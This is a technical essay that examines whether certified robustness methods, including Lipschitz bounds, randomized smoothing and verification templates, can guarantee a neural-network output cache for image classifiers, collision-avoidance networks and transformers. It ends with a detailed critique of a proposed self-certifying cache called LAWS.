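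Camera movement is an even bigger problem. In a small photograph with one vertical edge, where the two sides differ by 50 grey levels, shifting the camera by one pixel changes the 32 pixels along the edge in all three colours. The image then moves by √96 × 50/255 = 1.92, more than four times a radius of 0.42. Two unrelated CIFAR-10 photographs are typically about 20 apart, so that radius is about 2% of the distance between them.

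These radii are small partly because the proof has to cover the worst possible direction. Most everyday changes don't alter the label even at much greater distances, but a cache that requires proof can't reuse outputs at those distances. Hu and colleagues measure how many images have a region of a given size, not the share of later images that would fall inside one. The distances above suggest that this share would be close to zero for photographs, except with a fixed, low-noise camera.

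### Regions with other shapes

L-infinity regions tolerate brightness changes much better, because changing every pixel by one grey level is a distance of only 1/255, however many pixels the image has. In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021) certified a small, 94%-accurate MNIST classifier on 81.4% of test images at an L-infinity radius of 0.2. Within that radius, every pixel can change by up to 51 grey levels. But a handwritten digit is mostly black and white, so moving it sideways by one pixel changes some pixels by nearly the full range and takes the image outside the region.

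A verifier can also define the region by an expected change to the input. For another MNIST network, Fischer and colleagues considered rotations of up to 2 degrees combined with contrast changes of up to 10% and brightness changes of up to 1%. They divided the rotations into ten narrow ranges and proved that the label stayed constant for 95 of 100 images. With four ranges, they could prove this for 73%, because wider ranges require looser approximations. For rotations of up to 40 degrees, they could prove it for 15%, even with 200 ranges.

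Such regions are large in everyday terms and might be useful for caching scanned documents, but they are very thin. The rotated versions of one image form a curve in a space of 784 dimensions, and noise in a new scan of the same page will put it slightly off the curve. The verifier's approximation covers some space around the curve, but a cache would have to search for a suitable rotation and then check that the new scan falls within that space.

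The proofs were also slow. With ten ranges, the standard verifier took 38.5 seconds per image, and Fischer and colleagues' faster method took 13.4 seconds. If a forward pass through this small network takes 0.1 milliseconds, a cache entry would need 134,000 hits to save as much time as the faster proof took.

### How many hits repay a certificate

The same calculation works for any method. If certifying one entry takes c times as much compute as each hit saves, the entry must get c hits before caching it saves any compute overall.

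A cache that certifies the result of every miss can turn this into a required hit rate. If h is the hit rate, each entry earns h/(1 − h) hits on average, which equals c when

h = c/(c + 1).

If a certificate takes as much computation as one forward pass, the hit rate must exceed 50% for the cache to save computation, and if it takes as much as 99 passes, the hit rate must exceed 99%. Certifying only popular inputs can save more, but it requires predicting which inputs will be popular.

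For a Lipschitz-bounded network, c is practically zero, so the first hit already saves computation, not counting the cache search that every query requires. Comparing a CIFAR-10 query with 10,000 stored photographs takes about 31 million multiplications, while a forward pass through the LipNeXt network with 512 million weights takes at least 512 million. The hit rate needed to offset the search is therefore about 6% at most, and a good index would lower it further.

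Some methods require a long computation that is done once for all cache entries. Tobler and colleagues needed 19 hours to compute the bound for their larger network, as long as 6.8 million forward passes of 10 milliseconds each. A busy service with a high hit rate might save that much computing time in days. But the bound holds only for one set of weights. Retraining the model makes the bound and all the stored outputs useless, so the cache has to save that time before the next update.

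Randomized smoothing requires new computation for every cache entry. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tight certificate typically takes between 10,000 and 100,000 forward passes per input. If each hit saves one pass, an entry certified with 100,000 passes needs 100,000 hits to offset that computation, which means a hit rate of 99.999%.

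That comparison slightly understates what a cache hit saves under smoothing, because a system that relies on smoothing must also answer new queries by a vote over noisy copies. If each vote uses 100 copies, a hit saves 100 passes and the entry needs 1,000 hits, which still requires a hit rate of 99.9%. Each miss also takes 100 times as much computation as it would with the original network, so the cache must make up for that too before it beats the original network without a cache.

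### Attempts to make certificates cheaper

Smoothing is faster if sampling stops sooner. A 2024 method by Voracek, which Lin and colleagues include in their comparison, uses confidence bounds that remain valid whenever sampling stops, so the statistical guarantee still holds. The method cut the average time per image from 9.8 seconds to 1.2 on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 seconds to 24.9 on ImageNet, with nearly the same certified accuracy. This lowers the break-even point to roughly 12,000 single passes on CIFAR-10 and 20,000 on ImageNet.

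Lin and colleagues' own method runs the network only once, on the clean input, and approximates all but the last layer by a linear function around that input. It uses this approximation to estimate how the noise would spread the scores, then converts that estimate into a probability distribution over the labels. Drawing the 100,000 samples from this distribution is very fast because it doesn't require running the network again.

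The method took 0.7 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, it cut the time for one network from 690.9 seconds to 1.4, a factor of 494. In those times, ordinary smoothing on the same hardware could run about 7,000 forward passes for CIFAR-10, 9,000 for ImageNet and 200 on the Raspberry Pi. A cache entry on the Raspberry Pi would therefore need around 200 hits to make up for the time spent certifying it, the lowest figure among these smoothing methods.

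The resulting radius isn't proven to hold for the network. Lin and colleagues say their method preserves formal guarantees, but their theorem bounds only the error from converting one distribution into another, and only when the scores vary little. It doesn't bound the error of the linear approximation. With σ = 0.5, the noise moves a CIFAR-10 photograph by about 28, farther than the typical distance to an unrelated photograph. A linear function fitted at the original image doesn't reliably predict a network's behaviour that far away.

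The published results also support this. For networks trained without noise, ordinary smoothing at σ = 0.5 gave the correct, certified label for only 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0, which is worse than guessing among ten classes. The reported figure for the new method was 85.4%. If the smoothed classifier is wrong about most images, a method that certifies 85.4% of them as correct must be certifying some other function. A cache that used these radii would have no guarantee for either the original network or its smoothed version.

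Another idea is to get more out of existing certificates. *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2022) builds on the fact that two overlapping certified balls must have the same label, since any point in the overlap has only one label. The union of the balls is therefore certified too. A cache gets this benefit automatically when it checks a query against every entry.

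Cullen and colleagues search for a nearby point whose certified ball contains the original input's ball. If the larger ball has radius r₂ and its centre is a distance d away, the original input gets a new radius of r₂ − d. A cache could cover more inputs by storing the whole larger ball. They also add a third ball and use the limits of the pixel range. Their methods improved the radius for more than 80% of images in Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and the average gain was about 5%. For a CIFAR-10 radius of 108/255, that gain would amount to a tenth of a grey level.

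Part of that gain is questionable. Brau and colleagues explain that smoothing imposes a Lipschitz bound, and their formula implies that the exact certified radius can't grow faster than the distance moved. So r₂ − d can't exceed the original radius, r₁, and any improvement from a single larger ball must come from sampling error. The improvement may be legitimate if the estimate at the original input was too cautious. But a search that tries many points and keeps the best estimate will also tend to select estimates that are too high by chance. The same argument rules out any gain from a single larger ball in a network certified with a global Lipschitz bound.

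Finding the extra ball also takes time. On Tiny-ImageNet, Cullen and colleagues report that the time per image rises from 0.12 seconds to between 1.13 and 7.95 seconds, depending on the variant. A cache entry would need 9 to 66 times as many hits to make up for that time, and its radius would be only slightly larger than before. They also show that adding more than three balls is impractical, because the number needed to cover the remaining gaps grows exponentially with the input dimension.

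### Hits at an inner layer

Fischer and colleagues' faster method is more useful for a cache, although they designed it to speed up bound propagation. The values reachable from one region may all lie, at some inner layer, within a range that the verifier has already proved safe while checking another region. The verifier can then stop, because the earlier proof covers the remaining layers.

The researchers call such a stored range a template. The simplest template is a box with a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. In the small-patch test, an attacker may alter any 2-by-2-pixel square, so a verifier must check 729 positions on each MNIST image. About 94% of the positions matched a template made for the same image, and the total time fell by about half on one network. Across the networks and datasets they tried, verification became 1.2 to 2 times as fast for patches and 1.6 to 2.9 times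 as fast for the rotations and other geometric changes.

They also built templates from training images and tested them on images that the verifier had not processed before. This experiment comes closer to measuring a cache's hit rate than any of the certified accuracy scores. With up to 25 templates per digit at each of two inner layers, as many as 65.2% of the regions around these images matched a template. With one template per digit at each layer, 28.3% matched. Each region contains the image at its centre, so at least as many of the images would have matched on their own.

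Images of different people's handwriting can therefore share a certified region even though they are far apart in pixels, because the inner layers have already removed many of the differences that don't affect the label. A cache could run the first few layers on a new image and, if it found a matching template, return that template's label with a complete proof. This would be a formally verified version of the shortcut that Gopinath and colleagues tested in 2019.

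The savings are small because most of the computation happens before a match. The network has five layers of 100 neurons, and the matches occurred at the third and fourth. A forward pass takes roughly 120,000 multiplications, 78,400 of them in the first layer. A match at the third layer would save only about 20,000. To find a match, the cache may have to check 250 boxes with 200 limits each, though it can reject most of them after a few comparisons.

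Templates reduced verification time only modestly, even though skipping a layer during verification saves far more work than skipping one in a forward pass. The best total time for the MNIST test set was about 241 seconds, compared with 292 without templates. The templates with the highest match rate did not give the best time, because their more complicated shapes took longer to check.

A match could save more computation in a larger network, but the network's structure may delay the match. Fischer and colleagues point out that in convolutional networks, where each early neuron receives input from only a small part of the image, matches are hard to get until a late layer combines information from different regions. A match at that layer comes after much of the forward pass has been computed.

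### Networks with few inputs

Most of the difficulties with photographs come from the number of inputs, so a network with few inputs should suit a certified cache much better. The ACAS XU collision-avoidance networks have five: the distance to the intruder, two angles and the speeds of the two aircraft. If each input runs from 0 to 1, an L2 radius of 0.42 lets all five change at once by 19% of their range, compared with less than 0.8% for all the color values in a CIFAR-10 photograph.

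The queries also make cache hits more likely, because aircraft move smoothly and one reading is usually close to the last. The correct advice is also the same across large parts of the input space. In Gopinath and colleagues' data, a single pattern of neurons covered 28% of the recorded inputs. A certified ball also has some width in every direction, unlike their box, which holds two inputs fixed.

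With only five inputs, a verifier could start filling the cache before any queries arrive. Dividing each input's range into 20 intervals gives 3.2 million boxes, and the verifier could try to prove that the network gives the same label throughout each one. The proof would fail for boxes that cross a boundary between two labels, and queries in those boxes would go to the network. The manufacturer could compute the certificates once and copy them to every aircraft, so hits across the whole fleet would help make up for the computation. This method is impractical for CIFAR-10 photographs, because even two intervals per input would give more than 10⁹⁰⁰ boxes.

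But each cache hit saves very little computation. An ACAS XU network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and a forward pass takes about 13,000 multiplications. If that takes 10 microseconds, it would take 100,000 hits to make up for the time spent on a one-second proof. A three-hour proof, which the early solver Reluplex could take on a network of this size, would require about a billion. A cache that compared each query with its entries one by one would stop saving time at about 2,600 entries, though a regular grid of boxes would avoid that search.

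Memory use is another objection to a certified cache. Engineers developed the ACAS XU networks to replace a lookup table of about two gigabytes with networks small enough for aircraft hardware. Storing millions of certified boxes would use much of the memory that the networks were meant to save. A certified cache would better suit a system with few inputs and a long calculation, such as a large ensemble of networks that reads a few sensors.

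## Do the bounds survive in transformers and for text?

A large language model does enough computation that a certified cache would be worthwhile, but its input has many dimensions. Even in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, each token enters as 768 numbers, so a 100-token prompt has 76,800 dimensions. Transformers also contain attention and layer normalization, which ReLU networks lack, and both can greatly amplify a small difference between inputs.

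### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

An attention layer lets each token collect information from other tokens. For each token, it computes a vector called a query, along with the key and value that prefix caching stores. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and a function called softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The token's output is the weighted average of the values. Unlike the fixed weights in a ReLU layer, these weights depend on the input, so the same small change to the input can change the output slightly in one prompt and a great deal in another.

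*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. This is true even when each token is a single number. For example, if the tokens are 0, −10 and 10, and each serves as its own query, key and value, the first token's scores are all zero, so its output is the mean of the three values, 0. If the first token moves to 0.1, its scores become 0.01, −1 and 1, about two thirds of the weight goes to the value 10, and the output rises to 5.8. With the other tokens at −100 and 100, the same move of 0.1 raises the output to almost 100. The function gets steeper as the other tokens spread out, so without a limit on their spread, there is no limit on its steepness.

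Kim and colleagues also designed an attention layer with a finite Lipschitz constant. It scores two tokens by the squared distance between them instead of the dot product, and uses the same matrix for queries and keys. The bound on this constant in the L2 norm still grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens, and sharing the matrix made their language models noticeably worse.

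### Longer prompts, smaller radii

Standard attention has a finite bound if its input tokens stay within a ball. In practice they do, because a normalization layer rescales every token first. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that for n tokens of length at most R, the Lipschitz constant of one attention head is at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n),

where V is the matrix that produces the values and A combines the query and key matrices. Suppose both matrices have norm 1 and R is 15.5, about the average token length that Castin and colleagues measured in one version of BERT, an older language model. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the bound is then about 8,300 for a single head in a single layer.

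The bound grows with √n, so a prompt 100 times as long has a bound ten times as large. A better proof can't remove this growth at realistic lengths, because Castin and colleagues constructed inputs on which attention is that steep. A different bound doesn't depend on length, but it grows exponentially with R² and comes to about 10²¹¹ with the same numbers.

Attention is less steep on ordinary text. On extracts of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland*, the measured steepness of BERT's attention layers grew roughly with the fourth root of the length. In the trained GPT-2 it sometimes grew faster than √n, apparently because longer inputs also had larger token vectors. But each measurement gives the slope at one input, and a certificate needs the steepest slope anywhere in the ball. A cache that divided a margin by the measured slope would therefore get only an unproven estimate of the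 radius.

### Layer normalization

Layer normalization subtracts the mean from the numbers that make up one token and divides the results by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each by a learned factor. Adding a small constant ε to the variance prevents division by zero.

If a token's numbers are nearly equal, the division enlarges their differences. For example, with the learned factors set to 1 and ε at the common value of 10⁻⁵, the layer turns a token of two numbers, 0.001 and −0.001, into about 0.30 and −0.30. Swapping the inputs swaps the outputs, so changing each input by 0.002 changes each output by about 0.60. The largest factor by which the layer can enlarge an L2 distance is 1/√ε, or about 316. For L-infinity distance, Kim and colleagues give a bound that comes to about 243,000 for a token of 768 numbers, though they call it loose.

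Normalization divides the differences by 10 for a token with a standard deviation of 10. A bound for the whole network must hold even for the token with the smallest variance. A bound for one cache entry could use the variance measured in that entry's forward pass, provided it also proves that the variance can't fall close to zero anywhere in the ball.

LipsFormer, a 2023 design that Brau and colleagues describe, replaces every troublesome part of the transformer: the dot product, the normalization layer and the shortcut connections that add a layer's input to its output. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider designs like LipsFormer better suited to stabilising training than to certification. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 systematic review, gives only local bounds for standard attention.

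### Newer local bounds

*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) tightened the local bound by accounting for how each token distributes its attention. A small change in the scores affects the attention weights most when a token splits its weight evenly between two tokens, and hardly at all when nearly all the weight goes to one. The paper's formula limits this sensitivity to 0.5 for an even split and to about 0.02 for a 99%-to-1% split. On a large image transformer, the resulting bound was tighter than earlier ones across all heads and layers.

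For a cache, the attention pattern at the stored input isn't enough, because the pattern can change within the ball. The bounds for separate layers also still have to be multiplied together.

The same work contains evidence that better proofs would not help much with ordinary image transformers. One model classified 91.05% of test images correctly on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, but only 2.10% when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 2/255. For about 89% of the images, changing each pixel by at most two grey levels was therefore enough to change the model's label, so no sound certificate can guarantee the label against changes of that size. Training to reduce the sensitivity of attention raised accuracy under this attack to only 3.62%.

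The tightest certificates cover even less of the network. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) bounds the output of one attention head at a time. Ataei tested the method on every head of GPT-2 small. The bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those from linear bound propagation, and their error shrinks roughly with the square of the radius.

Ataei also finds that softmax is manageable and that the difficulty comes from the product of a query and a key that can both change. Finding the exact worst case is then NP-hard even with two tokens, but it takes only polynomial time if the query is fixed. The query is fixed in a model's first layer if the last token of the prompt stays the same. By the second layer, the last token's vector contains information from the tokens that changed, so its query changes too.

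Nobody has yet combined such results into a proof for a whole model. *BlockCert* (2025), which certifies simplified versions of transformer blocks, includes a theorem on how errors build up if each block has a known Lipschitz constant. The paper states that nobody can yet prove a constant of 1 for every block of a real transformer, so it assumes that constant and uses error sizes measured on test prompts.

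### Training a transformer to have a small bound

If the bound for an existing transformer is too loose to be useful, one alternative is to train a new model with a bound built in, as LipNeXt does for images. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) did this for language models with up to 145 million weights in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*.

They first changed the architecture by removing layer normalization and dividing the attention scores by the query vector's dimension instead of its square root. With this scaling, attention has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 as long as its inputs have size 1 or less. They also changed the shortcut connections. A standard transformer adds each block's output to the block's input, and each addition can double the Lipschitz constant. With 24 such connections, the new version adds 23/24 of the input to 1/24 of the output, so a block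 with a constant of 1 leaves the total at 1.

The training procedure then limited the norm of each weight matrix to a chosen cap after every step. One method scales down the whole matrix, and another, called a spectral soft cap, mainly shrinks the matrix along the directions in which it stretches vectors most. Both worked best with Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a known maximum size, so the procedure can calculate how much to shrink the weights at each step.

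Newhouse and colleagues compute the bound in two passes through the network. The first finds how large the activations (the numbers inside the network) could become at each layer. The second uses those limits to bound each block's Lipschitz constant and combines the results. They measure size by root mean square, which is the L2 length divided by the square root of the number of entries. For a change to a prompt, they use the size of the change in the token that changes most.

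The table shows results for models that predict the next token of internet text. The last column is the tolerance divided by the bound.

| Model | Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Input change certified for an output tolerance of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.1 |
| Constrained, soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 10⁻¹¹⁰ |
| Constrained, more training | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 10⁻²⁶⁴ |
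| LipsFormer, reimplemented | none | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 10⁻¹³⁰ |
| Standard transformer | none | none | 39.4% | none |

The model that matched the standard transformer needed four times as much training text, and its certified radius of 10⁻²⁶⁴ is too small to be useful. Double-precision arithmetic can't distinguish two numbers near 1 that differ by less than about 10⁻¹⁶, so the only input within that radius is the stored one. The cache can therefore reuse an output only when the new input matches the stored input exactly.

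The bound becomes this large because attention's Lipschitz bound contains the product of two activation sizes. If the activations could be ten times as large, the bound would be a hundred times as large. With a cap of 16, the largest possible activation size also multiplies from layer to layer, and each attention block's bound includes the square of the growth accumulated before it.

A bound of 10 is less practical than it looks, because it limits the root mean square of the change across all the next-token scores. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single score can change by up to about √50,000, or 224, times that amount. If the top score leads by 5, the certificate guarantees the same next token only for input changes up to 0.0016. This model also predicts the next token correctly only about half as often as the standard one.

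Small models do better. A character-level model trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. Its prediction loss was lower than a published baseline's, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been tuned carefully.

The bounds also need two adjustments before a cache could rely on them. With one of the methods, weight norms exceeded the cap by about 10% in practice, so the calculation must use the actual norms. The published formula for feed-forward blocks also divides by 1.1289 to account for the scaling of the activation function, but the network already divides the function by that number so that its slope never exceeds 1. For the model with a bound of 10, removing the extra division would raise the bound by roughly 6%, so the published formula makes the certified radius too large.

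### Small activations are evidence about a batch

Newhouse and colleagues argue that their network operates far from the worst case. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ was 160, far smaller than the bound allows. The largest activation in the standard transformer was 148,480.

This makes it likely that the true Lipschitz constant is much smaller than 10²⁶⁴, but it doesn't prove a smaller bound. The largest value in a batch is a lower limit on the largest possible value, while a certificate needs an upper limit that also covers prompts outside the batch. Small activations don't prove low sensitivity either, because a function that stays between −1 and 1 can still go from −1 to 1 over a tiny change in its input.

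A cache could legitimately use measured activations one entry at a time, by starting from their sizes at the stored input and proving how much they can grow within the ball. This would remove much of the excess that the attention blocks add to the bound. But if the weights of the twelve feed-forward blocks reach the cap of 16, each block would still multiply the bound by up to 11.6, and together they would multiply it by up to about 6 × 10¹². Any cache that takes its radius from a transformer's weights, as Magarshak proposes in LAWS, needs a way to avoid this multiplication.

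### A ball with one prompt in it

Even if a language model had a reasonably large certified radius, its prompts would still not vary as finely as images do. A photograph has neighbours at almost any distance, because each pixel can change a little. A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and each token has one embedding, so no prompt can contain a word 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog".

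The nearest other prompt therefore differs by at least one whole token. In the constrained models, each embedding has a root mean square of at most 1. Two embeddings of that maximum size pointing in unrelated directions are about 1.4 apart, which is about 900 times the radius of 0.0016. Similar words may have closer embeddings, but unless some pair is closer than the radius, the ball contains only the stored prompt. A prompt with a different number of tokens is in a different space, so adding "please" puts a query outside every ball around the original.

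Because prompts are discrete, a verifier can also work from a list of permitted changes instead of a ball. Ataei's method finds the exact worst case for listed token substitutions, even when the query changes, but only for a single attention head. A similar proof for a whole model would be valuable because it could cover far more prompts than a service could run through the model in advance. If each of ten words in a prompt has five acceptable synonyms, the list covers about 60 million prompts. Somebody would still have to write the list, and it would cover only rewordings that keep the sentence's structure.

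### The nearest prompt may need the opposite answer

Larger radii would run into another problem, because how much two prompts differ in wording doesn't determine whether they have the same answer. Suppose a cache holds the answer to "Is 97 a prime number?" The prompt "Is 91 a prime number?" differs by one digit and has the opposite answer, since 91 is 7 times 13. "Tell me whether 97 is prime" has the same answer but differs in nearly every position. Changing a single word can also change the question, as when "now" becomes "not" in "The valve is now open. Can I start the pump?"

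A model that answers both number questions correctly must give different outputs for them, so no sound certificate around the first prompt can include the second. The paraphrase is usually at least as far away by any distance that compares prompts token by token, so a ball large enough to reach it would usually include the reversal too. This limits even the exact robust radius, so better Lipschitz bounds or verifiers can't remove the problem. The balls must also be smaller for a model that more reliably distinguishes prompts with small but meaningful differences.

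### Two different distances

Semantic caches avoid this problem by measuring distance differently. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* gives the example of "how do I reset my password?" and "forgot login credentials", which should share a cached answer although they have no words in common. The paper's cache compares prompts with its own embedding model, a small network with 22.6 million weights trained on pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The language model that writes the answers never receives these embeddings.

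A certified radius in the language model's input space can therefore serve as the cache's threshold only if prompts with close embeddings are always close as inputs to the language model. The password example shows that they aren't, and such exceptions are common because the embedding model is trained to produce them. A Lipschitz bound on the embedding model wouldn't help, because it would prove the converse, that similar inputs have similar embeddings.

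The two distances do match if the certified network takes the embedding as its input, as when a company sorts support messages with a small classifier that reads embeddings. The cache could then check a certified radius in embedding space, but it would have to run the embedding model for every query, so a hit would save only the work of running the small classifier. *WARP* (2026), a method for correcting mistakes in text transformers, has a similar limitation. Its certificate uses the norms of just two weight matrices to guarantee a radius around a representation inside the network, so a cache would first have to run the transformer up to that layer.

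### One changed token

A language model generates an answer one token at a time. Each forward pass scores the possible next tokens, the model adds one of them to the text, and the next pass runs on the longer text. A certificate for one forward pass therefore covers the choice of only one token.

If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, a cached answer is valid for a new prompt only if every choice stays the same, so the smallest margin at any step determines the certified radius. Suppose the top token leads by 5 at most steps of a 200-token answer, but at one step "big" leads "large" by only 0.01. The radius is then 500 times smaller than a margin of 5 would give. Swapping those two words may make no difference to the reader, but the proof must still rule it out, because the chosen word becomes part of the input to every later step. After a swap, the two texts differ by at least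 one whole token, which is too large a change for any small radius to cover, and their meanings may diverge.

Many services choose tokens partly at random, so a prompt has no single correct answer. The natural guarantee is that the new prompt would produce each possible answer with nearly the same probability as the old one. Suppose the proof limits the difference in next-token probabilities to 0.001 at each step, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any set of tokens. These limits add up to 0.5 over a 500-token answer, so an answer that is certain for one prompt might have only a 50% chance of appearing for the other.

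## Does the proposed self-certifying cache, LAWS, deliver its guarantee?

LAWS (Learning from Actual Workloads Symbolically) is Magarshak's design for a cache that certifies its own entries, intended for language models and robot controllers. Magarshak claims that each entry can be proved valid from the model's weights alone, so an operator needs no trial period on real queries. The proof doesn't support this claim. As written, it can certify entries only for a model that gives nearly the same output whatever the prompt, and even a corrected proof would give no usable validity regions for a large transformer.

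### How LAWS is meant to work

LAWS starts with an empty library and at first runs the model on every query. It stores the queries in a trie, a tree in which each branch adds one token, so prompts with the same opening share a path. Once enough queries have collected at one point in the tree, LAWS fits an "expert" to them, a function that approximates the model on such queries with far less computation. The simplest expert returns a stored output. Others add a linear correction to that output, apply a recognised procedure such as arithmetic or filling in a template, or run a small neural network.

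Each expert belongs to one stored prompt. For each new query, LAWS uses the expert whose stored prompt is nearest, as long as that prompt is within a set distance of the query. Otherwise, it runs the model. Robots could share a library, so a grasp worked out in one household would be available in all the others.

The certificate rests on two theorems. Theorem 1 limits how far the model's output F, a list of scores for the possible next tokens, can move. If two prompts s and s′ of the same length first differ at a position where one has token t and the other t′, then

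‖F(s) − F(s′)‖ ≤ Λ · ‖E(t) − E(t′)‖.

Here E(t) is the embedding of token t, and Λ is a Lipschitz bound computed from the weights of all the layers.

Theorem 3 extends this to the experts. Let C be the largest distance between any two token embeddings, and let e be the expert's error at its own stored prompt. Then for every query, the expert's output differs from the model's by at most

e + 2ΛC.

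The proof goes from the query to the stored prompt and back. Replacing the query with the stored prompt changes the model's output by at most ΛC. At the stored prompt, the expert's output differs from the model's by at most e. Returning to the query changes the expert's output by at most another ΛC, because LAWS admits only experts that are no steeper than Λ.

If the tolerance δ is larger than this sum, LAWS treats the expert as certified. It then answers queries out to a distance of

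τ = (δ − e − 2ΛC) / (ΛC).

A cache could compute all of this without running the model on the new query, which is exactly what it needs.

### A certificate for every query at once

The error limit in Theorem 3 doesn't depend on the query, so, as Magarshak writes, "Any expert is correct on all inputs" and τ only determines which queries an expert handles. An expert built from questions about the weather would therefore have a valid certificate for questions about arithmetic. This is possible only if the model's output barely changes with its input, which the condition on δ requires.

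The condition δ > e + 2ΛC requires ΛC to be less than δ/2. By Theorem 1, no two outputs differ by more than ΛC, so every output of the model lies within δ/2 of every other. A cache holding a single output could then answer every prompt of that length within the tolerance, without a trie, a radius or other experts.

The full definition of LAWS is stricter still. It requires δ > e + ΛC(2 + H), where H is the entropy of the queries in bits, a measure of how unpredictable they are. With H = 10, the value in Magarshak's robot example, all outputs must lie within δ/12 of each other.

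Such a tolerance can't guarantee even the choice of the next token. An error of δ in the scores can change the gap between two tokens by up to √2 · δ, so reusing a stored output is guaranteed to preserve the top token only if that token leads by more than √2 · δ. If one output has such a lead and all the others are within δ/2 of it, every prompt has the same top token, so the certificate would protect the prediction only in a model whose prediction never changes.

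Suppose the model scores "Yes" 5 higher than "No" when asked whether 97 is prime, and "No" 5 higher than "Yes" when asked about 91. The gap between the two answers changes by 10, so the two lists of scores are at least 7.1 apart in L2 distance. ΛC must be at least that large, which means δ must exceed 14.1. An error of 14.1 could move the gap by 20, which is more than enough to reverse a lead of 5.

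Magarshak recognizes part of this problem. Theorem 2 proves that Λ must be large if a small change of token can greatly change the model's output, and a corollary concludes that LAWS must always run the model for high-precision arithmetic. But Λ is one number for the whole model. A model that can do such arithmetic has the same large Λ when someone asks it about the weather, so one demanding task makes the certificate unusable for every other task.

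### Why a good expert gets a worse bound

For an expert that returns a stored output, the return step in the proof adds nothing, and the error is at most ΛC. For any other expert, Theorem 3's bound is at least twice as high, even if the expert copies the model perfectly. This is because the proof adds the change in the expert's output to the change in the model's output, even though a good expert's output changes with the model's.

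According to a separate theorem, the error after the linear correction is about half the model's curvature times r², where r is the distance between the two differing embeddings. Magarshak infers that at r = 0.1 the correction makes the error a tenth of the stored output's. That follows only if the curvature is about the same size as the slope. If the slope never exceeds 1 but the curvature is 1,000, the stored output is off by at most 0.1, while the limit on the corrected output's error is 5. A certificate would therefore also need a proven limit on the curvature.

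LAWS lists recognised procedures, such as arithmetic, as having zero error. But the certificate is about fidelity to the model, and a correct adding routine will give a different answer whenever the model gets a sum wrong. That may well be better for the user, but it isn't what the theorem guarantees. LAWS also has to infer from a sample of queries that a procedure applies, and the next query may not fit the pattern.

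### Theorem 1 leaves out the later tokens

Theorem 1, which the argument so far has taken as given, is false as stated. It measures the difference between two prompts only at the first token where they differ, although later tokens may differ too. Magarshak's proof tracks how attention spreads that first difference to later positions, but it omits the differences that the later tokens themselves introduce.

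A very small transformer is a counterexample to Theorem 1. Its attention and feed-forward weights are all zero, so the shortcut connections pass every token through unchanged, each layer contributes a factor of 1, and Λ = 1. Each token's embedding is a single number, with A = 0, B = 0.01 and C = 1, and the model's score is the last token's embedding. The prompts "A A" and "B C" first differ in their first token, by 0.01, so under Theorem 1 their scores can differ by at most 0.01, but the scores are 0 and 1.

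The same thing happens with ordinary prompts. "Could you name the capital of Canada?" and "Could you list the primes below twenty?" first differ at "name" and "list". If those two words have similar embeddings, Theorem 1 tightly bounds how much the outputs can differ, even though the questions are unrelated.

A companion paper, *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (Magarshak, 2026), avoids this mistake by bounding the change in a token's keys and values only at the first position where two prompts differ. Under causal attention, later tokens can't affect that position, so the bound can leave them out. LAWS applies the same reasoning to the final output, which does depend on those later tokens.

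This error could be repaired by using the largest embedding difference at any position in the theorem, which would rule out the counterexample. That difference is at most C, so Theorem 3 would keep its form, provided each layer's factor limits the largest change in any token, as the proof assumes. The theorem on linear corrections would cover only prompts that differ in exactly one token, because its proof treats the first difference as the only one.

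Λ also needs a factor for the model's last step, a matrix that turns the final vector into scores. The formula multiplies together only the bounds for the layers, so if this matrix can stretch a vector tenfold, the bound is ten times too small.

### The size of Λ

For each layer, LAWS computes

κ = (1 + A · γ/ε) · (1 + M · γ/ε),

and Λ is the product of these factors over all layers. A is the Lipschitz bound for attention, M is the norm of the feed-forward weights, and γ and ε are the largest learned factor and the small constant in layer normalization.

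If A, M and γ are all 1 and ε has its common value of 10⁻⁵, each layer contributes a factor of about 10¹⁰, so Λ is about 10³²⁰ for a 32-layer model. The largest double-precision number is about 10³⁰⁸, so a program that applied the formula directly would return infinity.

Part of this comes from an error in the formula, which divides by ε where it should divide by √ε. As a result, it puts the largest stretch in layer normalization at 100,000 instead of 316. With the correction, a layer contributes about 10⁵, and Λ falls to about 10¹⁶⁰.

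These figures are for short prompts. Magarshak notes that the attention bound also grows with the square root of the prompt's length. At 4,096 tokens, that multiplies each layer's factor by about 64, so over 32 layers Λ grows by another factor of about 6 × 10⁵⁷.

Shrinking the weights would help only if they became extremely small. To bring Λ down to 10 over 32 layers with the corrected constant, A and M would both have to be about 0.0001, so the attention and feed-forward blocks would hardly change their input. Newhouse and colleagues reached a bound of 10 only with a redesigned transformer. Even with that bound, LAWS could not certify a small tolerance. Each κ is at least 1, so Λ can't fall below 1, and δ must always exceed 2C, twice the distance between the two most dissimilar tokens in the vocabulary.

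### The distance runs backwards

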